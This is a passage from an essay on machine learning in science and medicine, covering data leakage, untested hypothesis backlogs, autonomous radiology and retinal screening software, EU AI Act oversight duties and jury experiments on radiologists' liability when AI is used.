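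News outlets turned this into a claim that machine learning was causing a crisis in science. In *People Cause Replication Problems, Not Machine Learning* (2019), the computer scientist Shlomo Argamon replied that the researchers were at fault for using the tool badly. They would have noticed the problem if they had tested whether their groups were stable. To test this, a researcher changes the data slightly, for example by leaving out a random tenth of the patients, and runs the program again. If the same patients no longer end up together, the groups probably mean nothing. Argamon points out that scientists made errors like this long before machine learning. In the 1930s, influential studies in Iowa reported large IQ gains from preschool, which critics later attributed to statistical artifacts.

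Argamon is right that careful researchers could have caught these mistakes, and he objects more to the headlines than to Allen. But design also matters, because a program that always returns an answer makes it easy to skip a test that nobody requires. The experiments on automation bias give little reason to expect that a reminder to be careful will be enough. Stability is also weak confirmation. Groups can be stable because the samples came from two hospitals that handled them differently, and only data from patients elsewhere would reveal that.

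Data leakage is a more common way for a check to fail. Researchers normally judge a model by its accuracy on data they kept out of its training. Leakage occurs when information about the right answers reaches the model anyway, so the test looks independent but isn't. For example, images of the same patient may end up in both the training and test sets. A model may also receive a fact doctors record only after the diagnosis, such as a drug they give only to patients with the disease. The model then looks highly accurate until somebody uses it on new patients.

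In *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in Machine-Learning-Based Science* (2023), the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan collected reports of leakage affecting 294 papers in 17 fields. By 2024, their count had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields. The problem is widespread, but these totals can't be used to estimate the share of papers affected, because they include only papers that someone checked. The increase may reflect more checking as much as more mistakes.

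Kapoor and Narayanan also reanalysed studies that predict civil wars. Complex models had seemed far better at this than logistic regression, which political scientists had used for decades. Once Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the leaks, the complex models did only about as well as logistic regression. Mignan and Broccardo's simple formula for aftershocks also showed that a complex model had less of an advantage than it seemed, but there the cause was a weak baseline.

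Leakage also undermines the track records that people need when they rely on an opaque model. Kapoor and Narayanan suggest that researchers fill in a standard sheet explaining why each kind of leakage is absent. A test by another team on data collected after the model was trained is stronger evidence than the sheet, because the model can't have had access to answers that didn't exist yet.

### More hypotheses than anyone can test

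Models have made it much easier to come up with hypotheses, while most laboratory tests cost about as much as before. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists for a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about a quarter said it had shrunk. About 44% said the main bottleneck in their research had moved to later stages, such as doing experiments and collecting data.

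The surveyed scientists estimated that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, but they spent some of that time checking its outputs. Codreanu told Hall that 46% of those who saved time spent more than a quarter of it on checking, which is over an hour and three quarters for someone who saves seven hours. These figures are self-reported, and the survey recruited scientists through online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users.

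Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, studied what scientists do rather than what they report doing. They analysed over half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists had sent to ChatGPT. The scientists asked for clarification, checking or changes after about a third of their requests, and more often when the task required more expertise. They may have checked other answers outside the conversation, for example by running the code or looking up a reference, which the messages wouldn't show.

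A model can help a laboratory even if it adds to the backlog of untested hypotheses. If a laboratory can test 20 hypotheses a year and a model lengthens its list from 30 to 300, the laboratory may have better hypotheses to choose from. But it gains only if somebody can pick out the promising ones, which is difficult.

*Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026) reports a study in which 6,749 scientists rated research ideas that language models had derived from the scientists' own papers. The ratings covered, among other things, how new each idea was and how likely it was to be true. When language models rated the same ideas, they agreed only weakly with the scientists. A smaller model trained on the scientists' ratings did up to 27% better.

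The scientists' ratings were opinions about untested ideas, so the disagreement doesn't show that the scientists were right. They also preferred ideas that resembled their own, and a model trained to imitate them might learn the same preference. Only experiments can show whose ratings better identify true hypotheses.

Automated laboratories could work through some of the backlog. The biomedical data scientist James Zou, who builds AI systems for research, told Hall that these laboratories are still mostly limited to certain chemistry experiments, and that work with animals is much harder to automate. Automated laboratories can also be prohibitively expensive.

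Laboratories that test only the highest-ranked hypotheses learn how often those fail, but nothing about the good ones lower down the list. Unflagged mammograms pose a similar problem. Testing a few randomly chosen hypotheses each year would produce fewer discoveries in the short run, but it would show whether the ranking is any good. It would also provide the random sample that prediction-powered inference needs to estimate how many hypotheses on the whole list are true.

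## When should the model decide without the expert, and who answers for errors?

Hospitals have experts review a model's outputs to catch its mistakes, but an expert can also overrule a model that was right. In the knee-scan study described earlier, radiologists were wrong more often than right when they overruled the software. If expert review adds more errors than it removes, it may be better to let the software decide some cases alone, but someone then has to answer for its errors in those cases.

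### Separating the roles

In July 2025 Pranav Rajpurkar, an AI researcher at Harvard, and the cardiologist Eric Topol argued that radiologists and software should stop doing the same task together. RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025) summarises their editorial, which describes three ways of dividing the work:

- **AI first.** Software does the opening part of the job, such as collecting the relevant facts from the patient's records, and the radiologist then interprets the images.
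- **Doctor first.** The radiologist reads the images, and software then writes the report and suggests follow-up.
- **Case allocation.** Software handles some cases entirely, radiologists handle others, and the rest get both.

A hospital could switch between having software read images first and having doctors read them first. A trauma centre might have software read chest X-rays first at night, and have doctors read them first when it is training junior radiologists.

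A radiologist still interprets the images under the first two models, but case allocation can remove her. In Radiology Today, Rajpurkar calls case allocation the most promising approach, though he and Topol don't want complete automation. It is a form of deferral, and Agarwal and colleagues' calculations about who should read each chest X-ray support a similar approach. Rajpurkar and Topol want hospitals to test each arrangement in pilot programmes and publish the results, and they suggest that independent bodies certify how well a system works in a real clinic.

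The best argument for letting software decide alone is that an expert who checks it can add as many errors as she removes. Suppose a model is wrong in 20 of 1,000 cases and an expert corrects half of those errors. If she also overrules just over 1% of the 980 correct outputs, she cancels the benefit of her 10 corrections. If a better model is wrong in only 5 cases, she can correct two or three, and wrongly overruling one correct output in 400 would cancel that benefit. So as the model improves, she has to be more careful, while she sees fewer errors to learn from.

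Experts may also look less carefully once the software has found nothing. The British readers described earlier, who overlooked many of the cancers that the software had missed, looked at those cancers less often and for less time, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. A hospital that counts on expert review may accept weaker software than it would if nobody were checking.

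This arithmetic wrongly treats all errors as equally bad. Radiologists in the Swedish MASAI trial dismissed most of the software's flags, which spared many healthy women a recall. Their review would have been worthwhile even if they had occasionally dismissed a cancer. The argument for leaving the expert out is therefore stronger for cases the software clears with high confidence than for cases it flags.

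### What an expert can still add

Unusual cases are the main difficulty in dividing work between software and experts, because the software has to detect which cases it can't handle. A network may give a confident answer about a kind of case that was rare or absent in its training data. Tests don't provide much reassurance about rare diseases either, because even if the software catches the disease in all 100 test patients who have it, its true miss rate could still be about 3%. Radiologists miss rare diseases too, so a fair test would compare them with the software on the same patients.

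An expert may also know things that the image doesn't show. *AI and Radiology's Evolving Clinical Role* argues that radiologists combine findings with the rest of the patient's case, make judgements under uncertainty and work with other specialists, and that current systems can't do this. Agarwal and colleagues' radiologists were more accurate when they had the clinical history. A woman with a lump needs a doctor's attention even if her mammogram looks normal to software, but a clinic can ask about symptoms and send such women to a doctor automatically. The expert's extra knowledge is therefore a reason to allocate cases carefully, and it will matter somewhat less if software gains access to the same records as the radiologist.

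A further objection is that patients should be able to hold somebody accountable. They should, but an expert's signature doesn't always provide much accountability. A radiologist who has a few seconds to approve each image the software has cleared would take the blame for errors she had little chance of preventing, even though other people chose the software and its threshold.

Some patients will want a person to look at their images even if this doesn't make the result more accurate. A hospital can respect that by telling patients when software decides alone and letting them ask for a human reading. It would then need enough radiologists to do those readings, which would reduce the savings from using the software.

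### The dispute in New York

Mitchell Katz runs NYC Health + Hospitals, the largest public hospital system in the United States. On March 25, 2026, he told a panel of hospital executives, "We could replace a great deal of radiologists with AI at this moment." According to Radiology Business' *CEO of America’s largest public hospital system says he’s ready to replace*, he wanted New York to change its regulations so that software could read mammograms first and radiologists would check only the abnormal ones. He expected major savings and better access to screening.

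Another executive on the panel, David Lubarsky of the Westchester Medical Center Health Network, said that his network's software was better than people. He said that for women not at high risk, a negative result was wrong only about 3 times in 10,000. By comparison, telling every woman in the invented screening programme used earlier that she was healthy would be wrong only 60 times in 10,000. In MASAI, about 15 women in 10,000 developed an interval cancer after radiologists read their mammograms with the help of software. The women in Lubarsky's network may have been at lower risk, but his figure probably also leaves out many cancers that would appear later.

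The Johns Hopkins counts give a better idea of what Katz's plan would do. With a threshold of 75, radiologists would have read only 595 of 19,287 mammograms, and nobody would have looked at the images of 83 of the 164 women with cancer. With a threshold of 43, they would have read 6,963, and the mammograms of 13 women with cancer would have gone unread. Radiologists actually found seven of those 13 cancers. The lower threshold would therefore have cut their reading by nearly two-thirds but left seven more cancers undetected, or one for about every 1,760 unread mammograms.

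Mohammed Suhail, a radiologist in San Diego, told Radiology Business that AI-only reading would immediately lead to patient harm and death. The Hopkins figures suggest that some women would be harmed. Whether the plan would do more harm than good also depends on how radiologists used the time it freed, and on whether women now wait for screening or go without it.

Jack Brunner, the director of radiology for Los Angeles County's health department, disputes the savings. In AuntMinnie's *ARRS*, he says that radiologists account for less than 1% of the department's $9.2 billion budget, so replacing all of them would save less than $92 million. The department expects a deficit of $1.2 billion within four years. Brunner also thinks the technology isn't ready. His budget figures weaken Katz's financial argument but don't cover access to screening.

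Rishi Seth of Rad AI, which sells AI software for radiology, sided with the radiologists. In *Replacing radiologists doesn't remove risk*, he objects that people who talk of replacing radiologists assume they only analyse images. But Katz's plan was narrower than the word "replace" suggested, because radiologists would still have examined every abnormal mammogram.

### Systems that already decide alone

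American clinics have used autonomous software for years to screen for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can blind people with diabetes. A staff member photographs the patient's eyes, and the software reports whether the patient needs to see an eye specialist, without needing a doctor to interpret the photographs first.

The FDA allowed the first such system, IDx-DR, in April 2018. The American Academy of Ophthalmology's *Autonomous diabetic retinopathy screening system* describes the second, EyeArt, which returns a result in under a minute and works with two specific cameras. In 2024 the FDA cleared AEYE-DS for use with a handheld camera. IDx-DR is now called LumineticsCore, and in late 2025 its maker, Digital Diagnostics, was still announcing new clinics that used it. American clinics can charge for autonomous screening under a dedicated billing code, according to Optometry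 Times (2024).

Retinal Physician's *FDA Clears AI Device for Portable Diabetic Retinopathy Screening* reports two large studies of AEYE-DS. Sensitivity was 92% to 93%, specificity was 89% to 94%, and more than 99% of patients received a result. The last figure matters because the system in Thailand mentioned earlier couldn't grade many images taken in poor lighting.

Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 people with diabetes, and 100 of them have retinopathy that needs a specialist. With a sensitivity of 92% and a specificity of 90%, the software refers 92 of those 100, along with 90 people who don't need to go. It clears 818 people, eight of them wrongly. The specialist can identify the false alarms, and regular screening may catch the eight missed cases later. If many patients would otherwise never have an eye examination, these errors are probably acceptable.

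The FDA cleared AEYE-DS only for people aged 22 or over who have never been diagnosed with diabetic retinopathy (Glance, *FDA clears first-ever fully autonomous AI portable DR screening*, 2024). It tests only for that disease, so a negative result doesn't mean the eyes are healthy.

In Europe, software can report some normal chest X-rays without a radiologist. ChestLink, from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, received a CE mark in 2022, which allows it to be sold in Europe. It writes the final report when it classifies an X-ray as normal with high confidence, and it leaves all other X-rays to radiologists. The company estimated that this would automate 15% to 40% of daily reporting, according to Fischer (2022), *Oxipit scores CE Mark for first autonomous AI application, ChestLink*. The product is still certified, and the Swedish company Sectra now owns it, according to AuntMinnie's *Sectra completes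 acquisition of AI firm Oxipit*.

Researchers in Finland tested ChestLink on 10,000 chest X-rays from primary care. In a press release, Oxipit (2022) reported a sensitivity of 99.8% and a specificity of 36.4%, with no critical findings missed. The software left almost every abnormal X-ray for a radiologist and cleared a little over a third of the normal ones. Its designers gave up most of the possible reduction in radiologists' work to keep misses rare. The result for critical findings is hard to interpret without knowing how many the X-rays contained, and such findings are likely to be uncommon in primary care.

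Blake (2026), in *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports*, reports that breast screening software can now also work without direct review by a radiologist when it reports on normal mammograms. The company Vara received European certification for such software in September 2026. The certificate covers 32 countries, though each screening programme can still decide how many people read a mammogram. This use gives software more independence than it had in MASAI, where a radiologist read even the lowest-scoring mammograms.

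A service that lets software clear mammograms could have radiologists reread a random sample, but this would reveal problems slowly. In MASAI's early figures, radiologists found one cancer among about 5,000 low-scoring mammograms. If a service cleared 100,000 a year and reread 5% of them, it would expect to find about one missed cancer a year. It would learn more from cancer registries, which also include cancers that a second reading would miss, but it would have to wait longer for that data.

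American regulators are also considering software that drafts whole radiology reports. The FDA gave its breakthrough designation to Aidoc's chest X-ray system in June 2026 (Imaging Technology News, *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports*, 2026). *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation for Foundation Model Based Draft Radiology* (2026) announced the same designation for another system in November. The designation speeds up the FDA's review but doesn't permit a company to sell the product. Aidoc's reports are also preliminary, so a radiologist is still needed.

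### Can a doctor review the basis for an opaque output?

In the United States, software must meet four conditions to avoid counting as a medical device. One is the test mentioned earlier, that a professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation. The software must also work with ordinary medical information, support a professional's decision without replacing her judgement, and not analyse medical images or signals such as heart tracings.

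All software that analyses mammograms or chest X-rays fails the condition about images, so it is a device whether or not a radiologist can follow its reasoning. The review test matters for software that works from written records, such as a program that ranks treatments for arthritis.

The FDA's current guidance, which isn't legally binding, recommends that developers explain to the professional in plain language what the software is for, which information it needs and how they developed and tested it. They should also describe the patients in the data, so that a doctor can judge whether her own patients are similar, and report the results of clinical studies. For each patient, the software should point out missing or unexpected information.

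The developer of an opaque model could supply nearly all of this without being able to explain why a patient received a particular recommendation. Much of what the FDA asks for is a track record, which is what the reliabilists want. But the agency also says it helps professionals to see how the software's logic applied to the patient, and its examples use sources they can look up, such as treatment guidelines and published trials. They have no such source to check when a network has learned its own patterns from hospital records.

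The FDA doesn't think a professional can do this kind of review in an emergency, because there is too little time and automation bias gets worse. Software that predicts a heart attack or similar event in the next 24 hours is therefore a device, even if it uses the same information as software that predicts long-term risk. A sepsis alert would presumably count as a device for the same reason.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to design them so that the people overseeing them can understand their abilities and limits, notice malfunctions, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, override it and stop the system. Many medical AI systems will count as high-risk. A separate article requires organisations that use high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

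These duties don't yet apply to medical devices. An amending regulation came into force on July 27, 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines Introduces New Rules*. It postponed the duties until August 2, 2028, for AI built into regulated products, which the law firm COBALT says include medical devices. COBALT attributes the delay to unfinished technical standards and official guidelines.

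A radiologist could meet most of Article 14's demands with an opaque model. She can learn that biopsy clips cause false alarms and that flags mean different things on different scanners, and she can override any mark. To interpret a score correctly, she needs to know how often similar scores have meant cancer, which she can learn from local calibration. It is easy to warn her about automation bias, but a warning is probably not enough, since even the trained doctors in Qazi's first trial followed planted errors. A hospital could therefore comply with the article and still have a reviewer who catches few of the model's mistakes.

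Article 14 requires oversight that suits the risks and the system's degree of autonomy, but it doesn't require a person to review every output. A hospital that lets software clear normal X-rays could probably comply by monitoring the software's errors and keeping the ability to switch it off.

### How jurors judge a radiologist who disagrees

When a patient sues, an American jury may have to decide whether the radiologist took reasonable care. Grayson Baird, Michael Bernstein and colleagues tested how AI affects that decision. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* describes the experiment, in which 652 people read about a missed brain bleed and 682 about a missed cancer. The table shows how many sided with the patient.

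| What the participants read about the AI | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist didn't use AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI missed it too, and 1% of its negative results are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI found it, and half of its positive results are wrong | 48.8% | 73.1% |

Participants judged the radiologist more harshly when the AI had found what she missed. When the AI had missed it too, they judged her about the same as when no AI was used. Bernstein suggests in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) that people tend to think of AI as magic and sympathise more with the radiologist once they know it makes mistakes. Telling participants the AI's error rates clearly helped her in the brain-bleed case and helped less in the cancer case. At Johns Hopkins,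 more than 86% of elevated scores were false alarms, a figure a radiologist there could cite to a jury in her defence.

The same team then tested whether the order of reading matters. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 people read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that AI had correctly flagged. When she had read the scan only once, after seeing the flag, 74.7% sided with the patient, compared with 52.9% when she had read it both before and after seeing the flag.

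That gives hospitals a legal reason to have radiologists give an opinion first, although the evidence that this improves accuracy is weak. The second reading also takes time, and AJMC (2026) points out that nobody knows whether it would protect a radiologist when the AI misses the abnormality.

A different experiment, in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021), looked at doctors who followed wrong advice. It described a patient with ovarian cancer whose doctor accepted or rejected an AI's recommendation of either the standard dose of a drug or five times as much. The doctor's choice always harmed the patient, so accepting meant following wrong advice and rejecting meant overriding correct advice. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated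 the experiment and added German participants. They included doctors among the participants because German courts rely heavily on independent medical experts. Participants rated how reasonable the doctor's decision was, from 1 to 7.

| AI's advice and doctor's decision | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German doctors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
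| Standard dose, rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Higher dose, accepted | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Higher dose, rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

Every group thought that accepting wrong advice to give the standard dose was more reasonable than rejecting correct advice to give it. Doctors who gave five times the usual dose because the AI recommended it were judged about as reasonable as those who rejected that advice and gave the standard dose. Legal scholars had expected the law to punish doctors for following unusual advice from an AI, but these results give little support to that expectation.

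Tobia and colleagues predicted that the advantage of accepting AI advice would grow as AI became more common. But among American adults, the advantage for standard advice fell from 1.90 points in 2020 to 0.71 in 2023. The two studies recruited people through different companies, so the drop may not reflect a real change in attitudes. They also take their results as a sign that patients may not object strongly to doctors who use AI. The results are weak evidence about autonomous software, because a doctor always made the decision in their story.

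The participants read short written cases, without hearing expert witnesses or talking with other jurors. Most real claims settle before a jury decides, though lawyers negotiate with the likely verdict in mind.

If real juries behave similarly, a radiologist who fears a lawsuit has reason to usually agree with the software. Dismissing a flag is risky for her, while recalling a healthy woman mostly burdens the woman and the health service. In Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, Baird says that radiologists have an incentive not to disagree with AI and that patients face unnecessary tests and anxiety as a result. This incentive weakens one of the main reasons for having a radiologist review flags, which is that she dismisses most of the false ones.

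Fear of lawsuits may also change when doctors consult AI. Tinglong Dai, a business analytics expert at Johns Hopkins, built a mathematical model of that decision. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Liability Concerns* (2023) reports that doctors in his model overuse AI when they expect it to agree with them, instead of using it when they are uncertain. They would then consult it least in the cases where it could help most. Doctors may behave differently in practice.

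### When nobody has looked at the image

If software clears an X-ray without a radiologist reading it and misses a tumour, the patient could sue the hospital for choosing or monitoring the software badly, or the manufacturer for selling a defective product. The patient can't blame a radiologist for misreading the image, because no radiologist saw it.

*The impact of the introduction of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a 2020 review covering Britain and Ireland, found courts reluctant to hold developers liable, though courts had little experience with such claims at the time. A 2024 EU directive has since made the law clearer by treating software as a product, so a manufacturer can be liable for a defect even if it wasn't careless. Member states have until December 9, 2026, to put the directive into national law.

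A missed tumour doesn't prove that the software is defective. If the manufacturer says that its product misses 0.2% of abnormal X-rays and it does, the patient may have been harmed by software that worked as promised. With a human reader, a court could at least ask whether a competent radiologist would have seen the tumour. The hospital or manufacturer could compensate patients for certain misses without requiring proof of fault, and include the cost in the price of the service.

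The hospital seems the best party to answer first for these errors. It decides which patients the software may clear, it can often choose or negotiate the threshold, and it can compare cleared images with later diagnoses. A radiologist who signs a batch of reports without reading the images can do none of this, so making her liable would do little to prevent further errors. If the product performed worse than promised, the hospital could then recover some of the compensation from the manufacturer.
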